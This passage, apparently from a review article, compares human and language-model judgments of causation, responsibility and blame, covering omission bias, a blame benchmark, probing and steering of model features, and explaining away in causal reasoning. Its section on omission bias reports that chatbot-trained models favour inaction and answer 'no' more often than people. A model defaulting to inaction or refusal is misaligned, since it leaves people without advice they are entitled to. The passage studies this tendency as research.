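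Attention therefore seems to affect regret, but in these games it raised both kinds about equally, so it can't explain a gap between them. But in a third experiment, when 48 people first had to pick out some options to consider, their regret at not choosing the winner rose more than their regret at their own choice. Still, nobody in these games could keep what they had, as Paul did, so choosing a losing number always meant not choosing the winning one.

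### Which omissions count as causes?

Suppose a gardener agrees to water some plants while their owner is away, but he forgets and the plants die. They would have lived if he had watered them, so his omission is a cause under the but-for test. But they would also have lived if the Queen or any of millions of other people had watered them. The test therefore counts all these omissions as causes, while most people would name only the gardener's.

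If plants die because a gardener didn't water them, the Queen's failure to water them seems to be a cause too, since they would also have survived if she had. Some philosophers conclude that absences never cause anything. David Lewis accepted that all these omissions are causes but thought most were not worth mentioning. Sarah McGrath (2005) argues in *Causation by Omission* that norms help determine which omissions are causes. The gardener's omission can be a cause when the Queen's is not, because only the gardener was supposed to water the plants.

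Icard and colleagues' measure of causal strength also picks out the gardener, without needing a special rule for omissions. The plants die only if both people fail to water them, so the structure is conjunctive. Suppose that not watering has a normality of 0.1 for the gardener and 0.99 for the Queen. Each omission is necessary, and each is sufficient only in imagined versions where the other person doesn't water the plants either:

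gardener = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

Queen = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109

The numbers are made up, but the less normal omission always scores higher in this structure. Adding more people like the Queen can't bring the gardener's score below 0.9 or raise any of their scores above 0.109.

Similar reasoning may explain why people call actions causes more readily than omissions. If people find it easier to imagine an action not happening than to imagine someone acting who didn't, actions should seem more causal when the outcome needs both the action and the omission. The preference should reverse when either one alone is enough. Paul Henne and colleagues found both patterns in *A Counterfactual Explanation for the Action Effect in Causal Judgment* (2019). An explanation based only on physical force would not predict the reversal, since an omission exerts no force in either case.

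### Harm by action and by omission

In a story that Spranca, Minsk and Baron published in 1991, John will play the tennis star Ivan Lendl in the final of a club tournament. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, to which Ivan is allergic. In one version, Ivan orders the dressing and John says nothing. In others, John recommends it. In every version, Ivan gets a stomach ache, as John hoped.

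The original participants read all the versions, which could have encouraged them to look for differences. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore gave each of 313 Americans only one version. Participants still judged John's decision 0.45 standard deviations more immoral when he recommended the dressing. The difference was 0.47 in a second story, in which a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing. The tennis story is the better test of how people judge actions and omissions, because lying is also wrong in itself.

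Participants were also more inclined to think that John and the witness intended the harm when they acted. Some of the moral difference may therefore come from uncertainty about a silent person's motives. The study is less informative about causes, because its "causality" question asked whether John understood how his behaviour would affect Ivan, not whether he caused the stomach ache.

Participants expected slightly more regret from characters who had stayed silent, the opposite of the result for the investors. Jamison and colleagues suggest that people may see someone who actively does wrong as less remorseful, or may think that John would regret not doing more to win.

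This pattern is called a bias, but it may not be a mistake, since many people believe on principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. It looks more like a mistake when someone prefers inaction even though it carries a greater risk. Ritov and Baron found this preference in 1990, when people were reluctant to vaccinate a child even though leaving the child unvaccinated was at least as dangerous. Connolly and Reb later argued that the vaccination studies measured the preference poorly.

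### Omission bias in language models

The main studies of omission bias in language models test judgments about what someone should do, not what caused an outcome. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative US sample of 285 people on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes 13 of the dilemmas as conflicts between a moral rule and the greater good, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

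In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so a preference for following rules can't explain it.

The models were also more altruistic than people in the group dilemmas, but 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that this depended on whether helping others required action. The models chose to help about half the time when it did, but 99.25% of the time on average when helping meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that benefits many people. People helped about half the time in both cases. Much of the models' apparent altruism may therefore have been a preference for inaction.

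The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas and found the same omission bias, along with a tendency in most of the models to answer "no" however the question was worded. In an earlier draft, which reported 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in every model except GPT-4o. A third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In these dilemmas, changing the wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

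404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The first two rows of the table show the dilemma in both wordings. In the other two rows, the call hasn't started and the person is already helping.

| Situation | Question | What "no" recommends |
|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Doing nothing: stay on the call |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call and not help? | Acting: leave and help |
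| Already helping | Do you leave to join the call? | Doing nothing: keep helping |
| Already helping | Do you keep helping and miss the call? | Acting: leave and join the call |

A model that answers "no" to the first two questions advises the person to stay on the call in one answer and to leave it in the other, though the situation is the same. A model with only a "no" bias would answer "no" to all four questions. A model with only an omission bias would answer no, yes, no, yes, and one that always put the roommate first would answer yes, no, no, yes. Researchers therefore need to vary both the situation and the wording to tell these tendencies apart.

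Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found a tendency towards "no", although the study tested for a tendency to agree. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

### Does chatbot training cause these biases?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The version without further training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases come specifically from training a model to be a chatbot, since Centaur had further training too.

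The comparison covers only one family of models, and it doesn't show whether training on example conversations or training on human preferences causes the biases. Raters could unintentionally reward cautious advice, and they would rarely notice an inconsistency because they don't see the same dilemma in both wordings. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure the biases after each stage of training.

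### Newer models

The tendency to answer "no" has become small in some newer models but is still very strong in others. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas, mostly taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, to ten models in the summer of 2026. The models said whether they approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the share when "no" does. The bias is then

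b = p₊ − p₋

A model that ignores the wording scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74. GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08, GPT-5.4 mini +0.01 and Claude Sonnet 5 +0.07. When Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering, its score moved about 0.70 closer to zero. Reasoning made little difference to Luna's score and moved GPT-5.4 mini's score further from zero.

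Part of Sonnet 4.5's score came from its tendency to pick the last answer listed in the prompt. Oh and Demberg had found similar presentation effects in older models. A score near zero can also hide other problems. When Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels, Luna strongly favoured whichever label meant "yes". Most of this preference disappeared when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose".

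The models were more consistent when they could state a decision in their own words. Another model classified each decision, and these classifications correlated at about 0.87 with the original models' ratings of how acceptable each option was. Advice in ordinary conversation may therefore show less of the "no" bias than yes/no tests suggest, but removing the yes/no format would not remove a preference for inaction.

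It is less clear whether omission bias has shrunk, because searches found no study comparing 2026 models with people. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight mostly older models on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first question, the friend is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the model must say whether the driver should tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must say whether the driver should stop the friend. Answering "no" to both would leave the deer alive in the first case and dead in the second, so the two answers show no consistent view of what is best for the deer.

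The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the share was 49.1% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini was inconsistent in another way, answering "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of pairs.

These figures need care because "no" always means inaction in this test, so a model that simply favours the word "no" would appear to have an omission bias. Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The average share of double "no" answers was about 30% on these dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random sample of all those they had prepared. Five additional, newer frontier models also gave double "no" answers and showed the same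 difference between the two sets.

Asking the eight models to reason or state a moral principle before answering reduced the average share of double "no" answers but produced more double "yes" answers. Asking them either to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or to imagine the reverse situation before answering, made the results worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that when the choice is hard, models often start with an answer that favours inaction and defend it in their later reasoning.

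## Responsibility and blame

Someone can cause harm without being responsible for it, and can be responsible without deserving much blame. Studies that ask language models about responsibility and blame have reached quite different conclusions about how closely the models match people.

### Three people and one artillery strike

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, use a story in which these judgments can differ. During an artillery exercise, a general orders a strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings, A and B. Workers are cleaning inside A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader and the soldier under his command do. The platoon leader orders a strike on A, which injures the workers.

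If the general had cancelled the strike, the platoon leader had chosen building B or the soldier had refused to fire, the workers would probably have been unharmed. All three therefore pass the but-for test. But the platoon leader seems most to blame, because he knowingly chose the occupied building when he could have chosen the empty one. The general is responsible for the exercise, and perhaps for not having the buildings checked, but he didn't know about the workers, which at least partly excuses him. The soldier knew about them but was following an order.

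Attribution theories in psychology describe how people get from identifying a cause to judging responsibility or blame. In Bernard Weiner's theory (1995), people first consider whether a person or the situation caused the outcome. If a person did, they consider whether that person could have controlled it and whether there were mitigating circumstances, and then decide how responsible the person is. In Kelly Shaver's theory of blame (1985), people consider whether the person foresaw the harm, intended it and acted voluntarily, and then whether to accept a justification or an excuse. Someone can therefore remain responsible but receive less blame.

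Bertram Malle and colleagues (2014) argue that if someone caused harm intentionally, people next consider the person's reasons. If the harm was unintentional, they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. The general did not mean to hurt anyone, so the question is whether a general should have the buildings checked before a strike.

Yu and colleagues take five features from these theories. The table shows one way to apply them to the story.

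| Feature | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention (acted deliberately) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness (acted without pressure or orders) | Yes | Largely, since he could choose B | No |
| Foreknowledge (knew or should have known of the danger) | Did not know, but perhaps should have | Yes | Yes |
| Control (could have prevented the harm) | Yes, by having the buildings checked | Yes, by choosing B | Perhaps, by speaking up |
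| Duty to prevent the harm | Yes | Yes | Less clear |

Intention here means intending the action, not its result. The platoon leader deliberately ordered a strike on A, but he may not have wanted anyone to get hurt.

These theories mostly treat cause as a starting point for judging blame. In the blame-first theories described earlier, however, wanting to blame someone can affect whom people see as the cause.

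### Who is to blame for a failed lift?

Xiang and colleagues studied responsibility with a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength S from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can produce, and makes an effort E between 0 and 100% of it. Their force is

F = S × E

The contestants lift the box if their combined force is at least its weight, W. The researchers used 55 combinations of strength, effort and weight. In each, the contestants were equal in strength, effort or force, which helps to separate the three as possible grounds for credit and blame.

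GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 read text versions of these scenarios and rated from 0 to 10 how much each contestant deserved blame for a failure or credit for a success. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If a model assigned a probability of 40% to 5 and 60% to 10, its score would be 8. The human ratings came from an earlier study.

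The researchers then compared the ratings with seven formulas. After a failure, blame is proportional to 10 − F in the force formula and to 1 − E in the effort formula. In the counterfactual formulas, it depends on how easily each contestant could have changed the result by trying harder.

In one scenario, Ann and Bob (the names are added here) both have a strength of 5, and the box weighs 5. Ann makes 20% effort and Bob 60%, so they produce forces of 1 and 3 and fail. If Bob's force stays at 3, Ann needs a force of 2, which takes 40% effort. The formula considers every effort level above her actual one in steps of one percentage point, from 21% to 100%. Of these 80 levels, 61 would have lifted the box:

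P(Ann) = 61/80 = 0.76

Bob would have needed 80% effort, which 21 of his 40 higher levels reach, so P(Bob) = 21/40 = 0.53. One formula uses only the contestant's own chance of changing the result. Another gives a contestant less blame when the partner could easily have changed it. The both-agent formula averages the two:

blame for Ann = (0.76 + (1 − 0.53)) / 2 = 0.62

blame for Bob = (0.53 + (1 − 0.76)) / 2 = 0.38

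The ensemble formula averages this result with the effort formula. The table also includes a made-up scenario in which Cara (strength 10, effort 30%) and Dan (strength 5, effort 60%) fail to lift a box that weighs 7.

| Formula for blame | Ann | Bob | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force (10 − F) | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Effort (1 − E) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both-agent counterfactual | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
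| Ensemble | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The formulas use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. All four formulas assign Ann more blame than Bob, so a judge who blames her more could be using any of them. The formulas give different results for Cara and Dan, who produced the same force even though Cara held back much more of her strength.

When a stronger contestant made less effort than a weaker one, people blamed the stronger contestant, while the three models blamed both about equally. When the contestants made the same effort, people blamed them similarly, but the models blamed the weaker one more. The models, unlike people, therefore blamed contestants for being weak.

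People's ratings fit the ensemble formula closely, with correlations of 0.92 for blame and 0.90 for credit. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the force formula describes the models best.

| Correlation of the model's ratings | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame: with people's ratings | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Blame: with the force formula | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Credit: with people's ratings | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
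| Credit: with the force formula | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

GPT-4's credit judgments correlate at 0.90 with people's, but that alone doesn't show that it judges teamwork as they do. When the contestants are equally strong, the one who tries harder also produces more force, so a judge who looks at effort and one who looks at force will favour the same person. The scenarios with equal effort or equal force distinguish the two kinds of judge.

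However, the evidence for a force rule is stronger for blame than for credit. All three models' credit ratings correlated more closely with people's ratings than with the force formula, so force alone does not fully describe how the models gave credit. The researchers chose that formula as the best for credit and blame combined. *Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues), supports the distinction between credit and blame. The ten models it tested, from three companies, relied mainly on force but differed from people when judging failures rather than successes.

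In a second experiment, the original three models decided how large a bonus to give each contestant. The contestants hadn't known about the bonus, so they could not have tried harder to get it. The bonuses people gave followed effort almost exactly, with correlations of 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes. The bonuses the models gave again fit force best, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.95.

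It is unclear why the models favoured force. Xiang and colleagues suggest that people value effort because it signals that someone wants to contribute and is likely to improve, while text on the internet may emphasise results. The models might also be poor at working out what the contestants could have done, or might not treat it as relevant. Researchers could distinguish these last two possibilities by telling a model that the contestants will work together again. If its ratings then followed effort, it could evidently use the information but had not treated it as relevant before.

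Models also differ from people when they judge their own failures. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of Llama-3.3-70B agents play a game in which locations with larger rewards also carried a higher chance of capture by a predator. Each agent chose one of nine locations, and the pair went to the midpoint. After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame between themselves, and the researchers compared their answers with those of 764 people.

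Both people and agents claimed a larger share of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures, but the gap was smaller for agents, at 3 percentage points compared with 8. A person's share rose by 4.2 points after a success and 6.6 after a failure for each step by which their choice was riskier than their partner's. For agents, the figures were 4.9 and 3.6, so after a failure their division of blame depended less on who had taken the bigger risk than people's did. The study tested only one model and gave the agents personas to vary their taste for risk, so other models may behave differently.

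### 7,639 questions labelled by two experts

Yu and colleagues' benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese covers deception, orders and duty of care, none of which are involved in lifting a box. In each question, a model reads a story with a bad outcome and rates either a character's responsibility or the character's blame as "high", "medium", "low" or "no". Most questions use stories built from 11 templates based on classic scenarios such as traffic accidents, food allergies and the artillery strike. The rest use rewritten posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

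The benchmark's human standard is narrow. Its correct answers come from two experts in social psychology, so they don't measure public opinion. The experts independently answered 8,800 questions using the same written guidelines, and the benchmark keeps only the 86.8% on which they agreed.

Grok-4.3 had the highest average accuracy of the 32 models, 58.0%. GPT-5-mini scored highest on responsibility (56.9%) and Grok-4.3 on blame (60.0%). A program that always gave the most common answer in each part of the benchmark scored about 41% on responsibility and 31% on blame. The best models scored well above this program, but their answers were much further from the experts' answers than the experts' answers were from one another. The 32 models did not include the most capable ones of late 2026.

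Yu and colleagues also checked whether models ranked the characters within a story in the same order as the experts. A model that always chose one level too low would get every answer wrong but rank the characters perfectly. On average, the models were more accurate on responsibility (43.1%) than on blame (39.8%), but they ranked the characters better on blame. They could often tell who deserved more blame without agreeing with the experts on how much. Their rankings were worse for chains of command like the one in the artillery story. Grok-4.3's responsibility rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the experts' in stories without special relationships between the characters, but 0.32 in chains of command.

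Larger models did better. Among the 23 open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters, size (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy. But newer models also tend to have better training. Accuracy on responsibility rose from 37.8% for Qwen2-7B to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 48.4% for Qwen3-8B, although these models are nearly the same size.

Telling models to analyse the five features before answering raised average accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.9%, while asking them to think step by step raised it to 43.1%. Similarly, in the HCR-Reasoner results on causal stories, most models improved little from identifying norms and intentions until fixed rules combined them. Here, though, a fixed rule that Yu and colleagues based on attribution theory matched the experts on only 34% of responsibility questions and 47% of blame questions, even when given the correct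 values of all five features. Knowing which features matter evidently isn't enough to reproduce the experts' judgments.

Features that none of these theories include can also affect a model's verdict. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) changed the gender of the people in accounts of conflicts. When the other party was a woman, the odds that a model found the writer guilty were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high, depending on the model. At those odds, a 20% chance of a guilty verdict would rise to between 40% and 70%. Yu and colleagues randomised the names and genders of the characters in their template stories, which should prevent this bias from systematically favouring one role, but the bias can still affect individual answers.

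### Finding and changing the features inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Yu and colleagues tested whether the five features could be read from these states in five small models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the states. For a hidden state z, the probe estimates the probability that a feature is present, such as whether the platoon leader acted deliberately:

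p = σ(w · z + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For the template stories, the researchers trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth, so it could not succeed just by recognising a familiar setting.

The probes detected intention and duty best, with close to 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen models, where guessing would give 50%. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, and the results for control and voluntariness varied between models. The probes could already detect these features at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. In the two smallest models, however, a classifier that used only the letters in the story sometimes did as well as the probe, so the probe might have been detecting the story's wording rather than the features.

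A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore changed the hidden state just before the model gave its answer, a technique known as steering:

z′ = z ± αv

The direction v comes from the probe's weights, after removing what they share with the probes for the other features, and α sets the size of the change. Adding v should make the model respond as if, say, the platoon leader had acted more deliberately, and so raise its rating of his responsibility or blame. Subtracting v should lower it. A feature passed if the ratings moved as expected in reliably more than half of the questions, and if the change worked better than both a change in a random direction and one based on a probe trained with shuffled labels.

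The researchers tested 50 combinations of five models, five features and two kinds of judgment. When they changed a layer about 60% of the way through the model, 33 combinations passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the last layer. The features intention and duty passed in all five models at the 60% and 80% points. Control passed least often.

These results show that changing the model along these directions can change its verdict, but not that the model normally uses them to reach its verdict. Just before the model answers, its hidden state also contains information about the coming answer. If the model tends to give higher ratings to people who acted deliberately, a probe for intention could partly be detecting a high rating. The researchers also made changes at the end of the prompt, before the model had started reasoning, where this is less of a concern. Some of these changes worked,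 particularly in the Llama models, but the results were uneven.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model agrees with people. Llama-3.2-1B passed for intention and duty but matched the experts on only about 14% of the responsibility questions.

### Responsibility for an illness

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) compares models with ordinary people. It adapts a 2024 study in which two otherwise identical patients need the same kidney, and Patient A gets it because Patient B smokes, drinks heavily, abuses drugs or eats badly. Participants rated Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, the kidney disease and not getting the kidney on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning.

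| Is Patient B responsible for... | People | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney disease | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The reasoning models' average ratings were almost identical to people's, while the other models gave lower ratings on two of the three questions. Switching on reasoning in the same model usually raised its ratings on those two. When Patient B had stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis, both people and models gave almost the same ratings for the behaviour itself but lower ratings for not getting the kidney, by 0.79 points among people and 0.89 among models.

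The agreement was much weaker in a second set of stories, where Patient B had always stopped and had the same medical prospects as Patient A. The researchers varied whether the patients knew the behaviour could damage their kidneys, could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing. Participants chose who should get the kidney and rated four statements from 1 to 7. The columns for people and all models average the three versions.

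| Statement | People | All models | Models, patients knew | Models, no easy way of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding by Patient B's behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 | 6.21 |
| Patient B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| Not getting the kidney was Patient B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 1.45 |

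People's average ratings differed by at most 0.61 points between the versions. The models' ratings of responsibility for the kidney failure were close to people's when the patients knew the risk, but about three points lower when the patients could not easily have known about it. The models treated patients who had received wrong advice much like those who had no access to the information.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models will rate someone as responsible for an outcome but tend not to rate the outcome as that person's fault. The two sets of stories differ in more than the wording, so comparing them is not a clean test of this. When Patient B had stopped the behaviour in the original stories, the models' average rating of responsibility for not getting the kidney was 2.92 out of 5. When the patients knew the risk, the models' rating of fault was 3.82 out of 7. Both ratings are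 just below the middle of their scales, so much of the apparent difference between "responsible" and "at fault" could come from the versions in which Patient B didn't know the risk.

The largest difference was in who got the kidney. 67.6% of people chose Patient A, while the models chose to decide at random 82.6% of the time. The models' figure stayed above 70% when "flip a coin" replaced "decide randomly" but fell to 59% for "decline to choose", so the choice doesn't seem to be just another case of omission bias. When each question came in a separate conversation, the figure fell to 64%.

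The researchers examined 279 decisions in which a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of them, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness, though this figure comes from a fairly crude keyword search. Choosing at random is not clearly a mistake, because ethicists disagree about whether patients' past behaviour should affect their treatment.

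### Do these results conflict?

The studies report very different levels of agreement between models and people, and much of the difference comes from what they measured. In the box-lifting experiment, GPT-4's blame ratings correlated with people's at only 0.46. The best model on Yu and colleagues' benchmark gave the experts' answer 58% of the time, while the reasoning models in the kidney study matched people almost exactly. The kidney study compared averages over many models and several versions of a story, which can match people's averages even if individual models are often wrong in opposite directions. The benchmark marked every answer separately, and the box-lifting study tested whether GPT-4's ratings rose and fell in the same scenarios as people's.

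The two studies also tested different models. Those in the box-lifting experiment date from 2024 and answered without reasoning. All but one of the models in the kidney study came out in 2025 or 2026, and the reasoning models were the ones that matched people on all three questions.

It remains unsettled how much ignorance should excuse someone. The guidelines for the two experts told them to consider what a character knew, and attribution theories treat such knowledge as important. In the kidney study, people gave it little weight and the models gave it a lot. A model that readily excused people who didn't know better could therefore agree with the experts but disagree with the public. People may give knowledge more weight in other stories, since adults in an experiment described earlier excused a hedgehog that took pens without knowing the rule.

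None of these studies asked the same participants about cause, responsibility and blame separately. The artillery story would suit such a test. Researchers could vary whether the general knew about the workers and whether the platoon leader had a choice, then ask a large sample of ordinary people and current models all three questions. If a model's ratings of cause matched people's but its ratings of blame did not, they could check whether knowledge or freedom of choice accounted for the difference.

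## Estimating how likely a cause is

When researchers ask a model who broke the merry-go-round horse in a story, they judge its answer by what most people say. They can also check a model's estimates of how likely a cause is against probability theory, which rules out some combinations of answers. People often give those combinations, so a model that matched people would repeat their mistakes.

### Two causes of a wet lawn

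Suppose it rains on 20 of every 100 nights, and a timer runs the sprinkler on 20 of every 100, whatever the weather. Either one always wets the lawn. This is a common-effect structure, with two independent causes and one effect. On average, 4 of every 100 nights have both rain and the sprinkler, 16 have only rain, 16 have only the sprinkler, and 64 have neither.

Before you look at the lawn, knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help you judge whether it rained. It rained on 4 of the 20 nights when the sprinkler ran and on 16 of the other 80, which is 20% in each case. The lawn is wet on 36 mornings, and it rained before 20 of them, so seeing a wet lawn raises the chance of rain to 56%. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance falls back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass. Psychologists call this effect explaining away.

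The last column of the table adds an unmentioned cause, such as a neighbour's hose, that wets the lawn on a quarter of all nights.

| What you know | Chance of rain, no other causes | Chance of rain, with the hose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% |
| The lawn is wet | 20/36 = 56% | 20/52 = 38% |
| The lawn is wet and the sprinkler ran | 4/20 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| The lawn is wet and the sprinkler did not run | 16/16 = 100% | 16/32 = 50% |

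The gap between the last two rows measures the strength of explaining away. The gap is 80 points without the hose and 30 with it, so weak explaining away is not always a mistake. Explaining away can even reverse if the causes are not independent. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two types of mosquito that carry the same fever. If both rarely bite but almost always bite together, a patient with the fever who learns that one type bit them should think it more likely that the other did too.

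### How people depart from the rules

In a 2017 study by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann, 48 students at New York University learned about causes in economics, sociology or the weather. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The students then answered 11 kinds of question on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, they rated how likely a society with high mobility and high urbanisation is to have low interest in religion.

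The students explained away only weakly. When the effect was present, their estimate for one cause was about 10 points lower if the other cause was present than if it was absent. When they knew nothing about the effect, they thought one cause more likely if the other was present, although the instructions described the causes as independent.

*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) reports that many other experiments have also found that people link independent causes and show weak explaining away. Unmentioned causes like the hose can't account for the link between independent causes. They don't seem to fully account for the weak explaining away either, because people showed less of it than causal Bayes nets fitted to their own answers.

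Rehder proposes that people imagine only a few possible situations, starting with those that fit the causal story best. For the lawn, these are a night with rain, the sprinkler and wet grass, and a night with none of them. In a small sample that starts with these nights, rain and the sprinkler occur together too often, so they seem linked. Rehder tested this with a causal structure in which one cause has two effects that both influence a fourth event. People wrongly linked the two effects when every cause made its effect more likely. When the cause in one of the four links made its effect less likely, no situation fitted the whole story and the error disappeared, as Rehder had predicted.

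### Models that keep to the stated causes

The first comparison of models with these students, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested four models. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead judged one cause more likely when the other was present, and they also treated the independent causes as more related than the students did. Some of the difference between the models and the students could come from the answer format, because the students moved a slider that started at 50 and the models typed a number.

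In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder extended the comparison to more than 20 models. They gave the models the same 11 kinds of question in the same three subject areas. The questions have no single correct number, because the stories don't say how common the causes are or how strongly they act. The researchers therefore looked at differences between answers:

explaining away = P(cause 1, given the effect and no cause 2) − P(cause 1, given the effect and cause 2)

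independence violation = the size of the difference between P(cause 1, given cause 2) and P(cause 1, given no cause 2)

A coherent reasoner who accepts the story should score above zero on explaining away and exactly zero on independence violation. Of the 30 models and model settings tested in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), 27 explained away at least slightly, and 24 did so more strongly than the students, most of them by a wide margin. Most models kept the causes independent, but eight violated independence by more than five points when they answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's o3 had no violation.

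Most models follow the rules of probability more closely than people do on these questions. This difference is easy to miss in an overall comparison because the best models' answers had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students'. The correlation was high partly because both groups judged the effect more likely when more causes were present.

### Room for unmentioned causes

To compare how much weight people and models gave to the stated causes, the researchers fitted this formula to their answers:

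P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when their cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect by itself, and b is the chance that something unmentioned does. In the lawn example, m₁ and m₂ are both 1, and b is 0 without the hose and 0.25 with it.

Subtracting b from the average strength gives a score for how much a person or model relies on the stated causes. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the maximum of 1. The students gave more weight to other influences and did not treat the stated causes as certain to work.

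It is unclear whether it is better to consider causes outside the story or ignore them, because nobody told the students or the models which to do. Someone solving a textbook problem should probably ignore them, but in real societies many things besides urbanisation and religion influence social mobility. Dettki notes that a low value of b is not always best. The students may therefore have been sensible to allow for other causes, but they were still wrong to believe that independent causes tend to occur together.

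### Irrelevant text and step-by-step reasoning

The researchers also replaced meaningful names in the prompts with random strings of letters and digits, which makes it harder to rely on knowledge of economics or the weather. Their second change was to add irrelevant text, such as a definition of interest rates in an unrelated problem.

Adding irrelevant text made many models explain away less, and more models violated independence. Asking them to reason step by step largely restored explaining away. The violations were still smaller than the students', but the students had read the original version without the extra text, so people might also do worse with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers in all eight combinations of names, extra text and reasoning.

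Reasoning helped weaker models most. It raised the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers and the students' by 0.50, to about 0.85. With reasoning, that model also explained away, which it had not done when answering directly. But reasoning slightly weakened explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, and it made independence violations worse in a few models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Chains, and causes that work only together

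Other studies have found patterns that people and models share. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues (2024), in *Biased Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 320 people how likely one event was to lead to another. In one story, criminalising sex work increases the profits of criminal organisations, which can lead to more gender-based crime. The question was how likely the higher profits were to lead to more crime.

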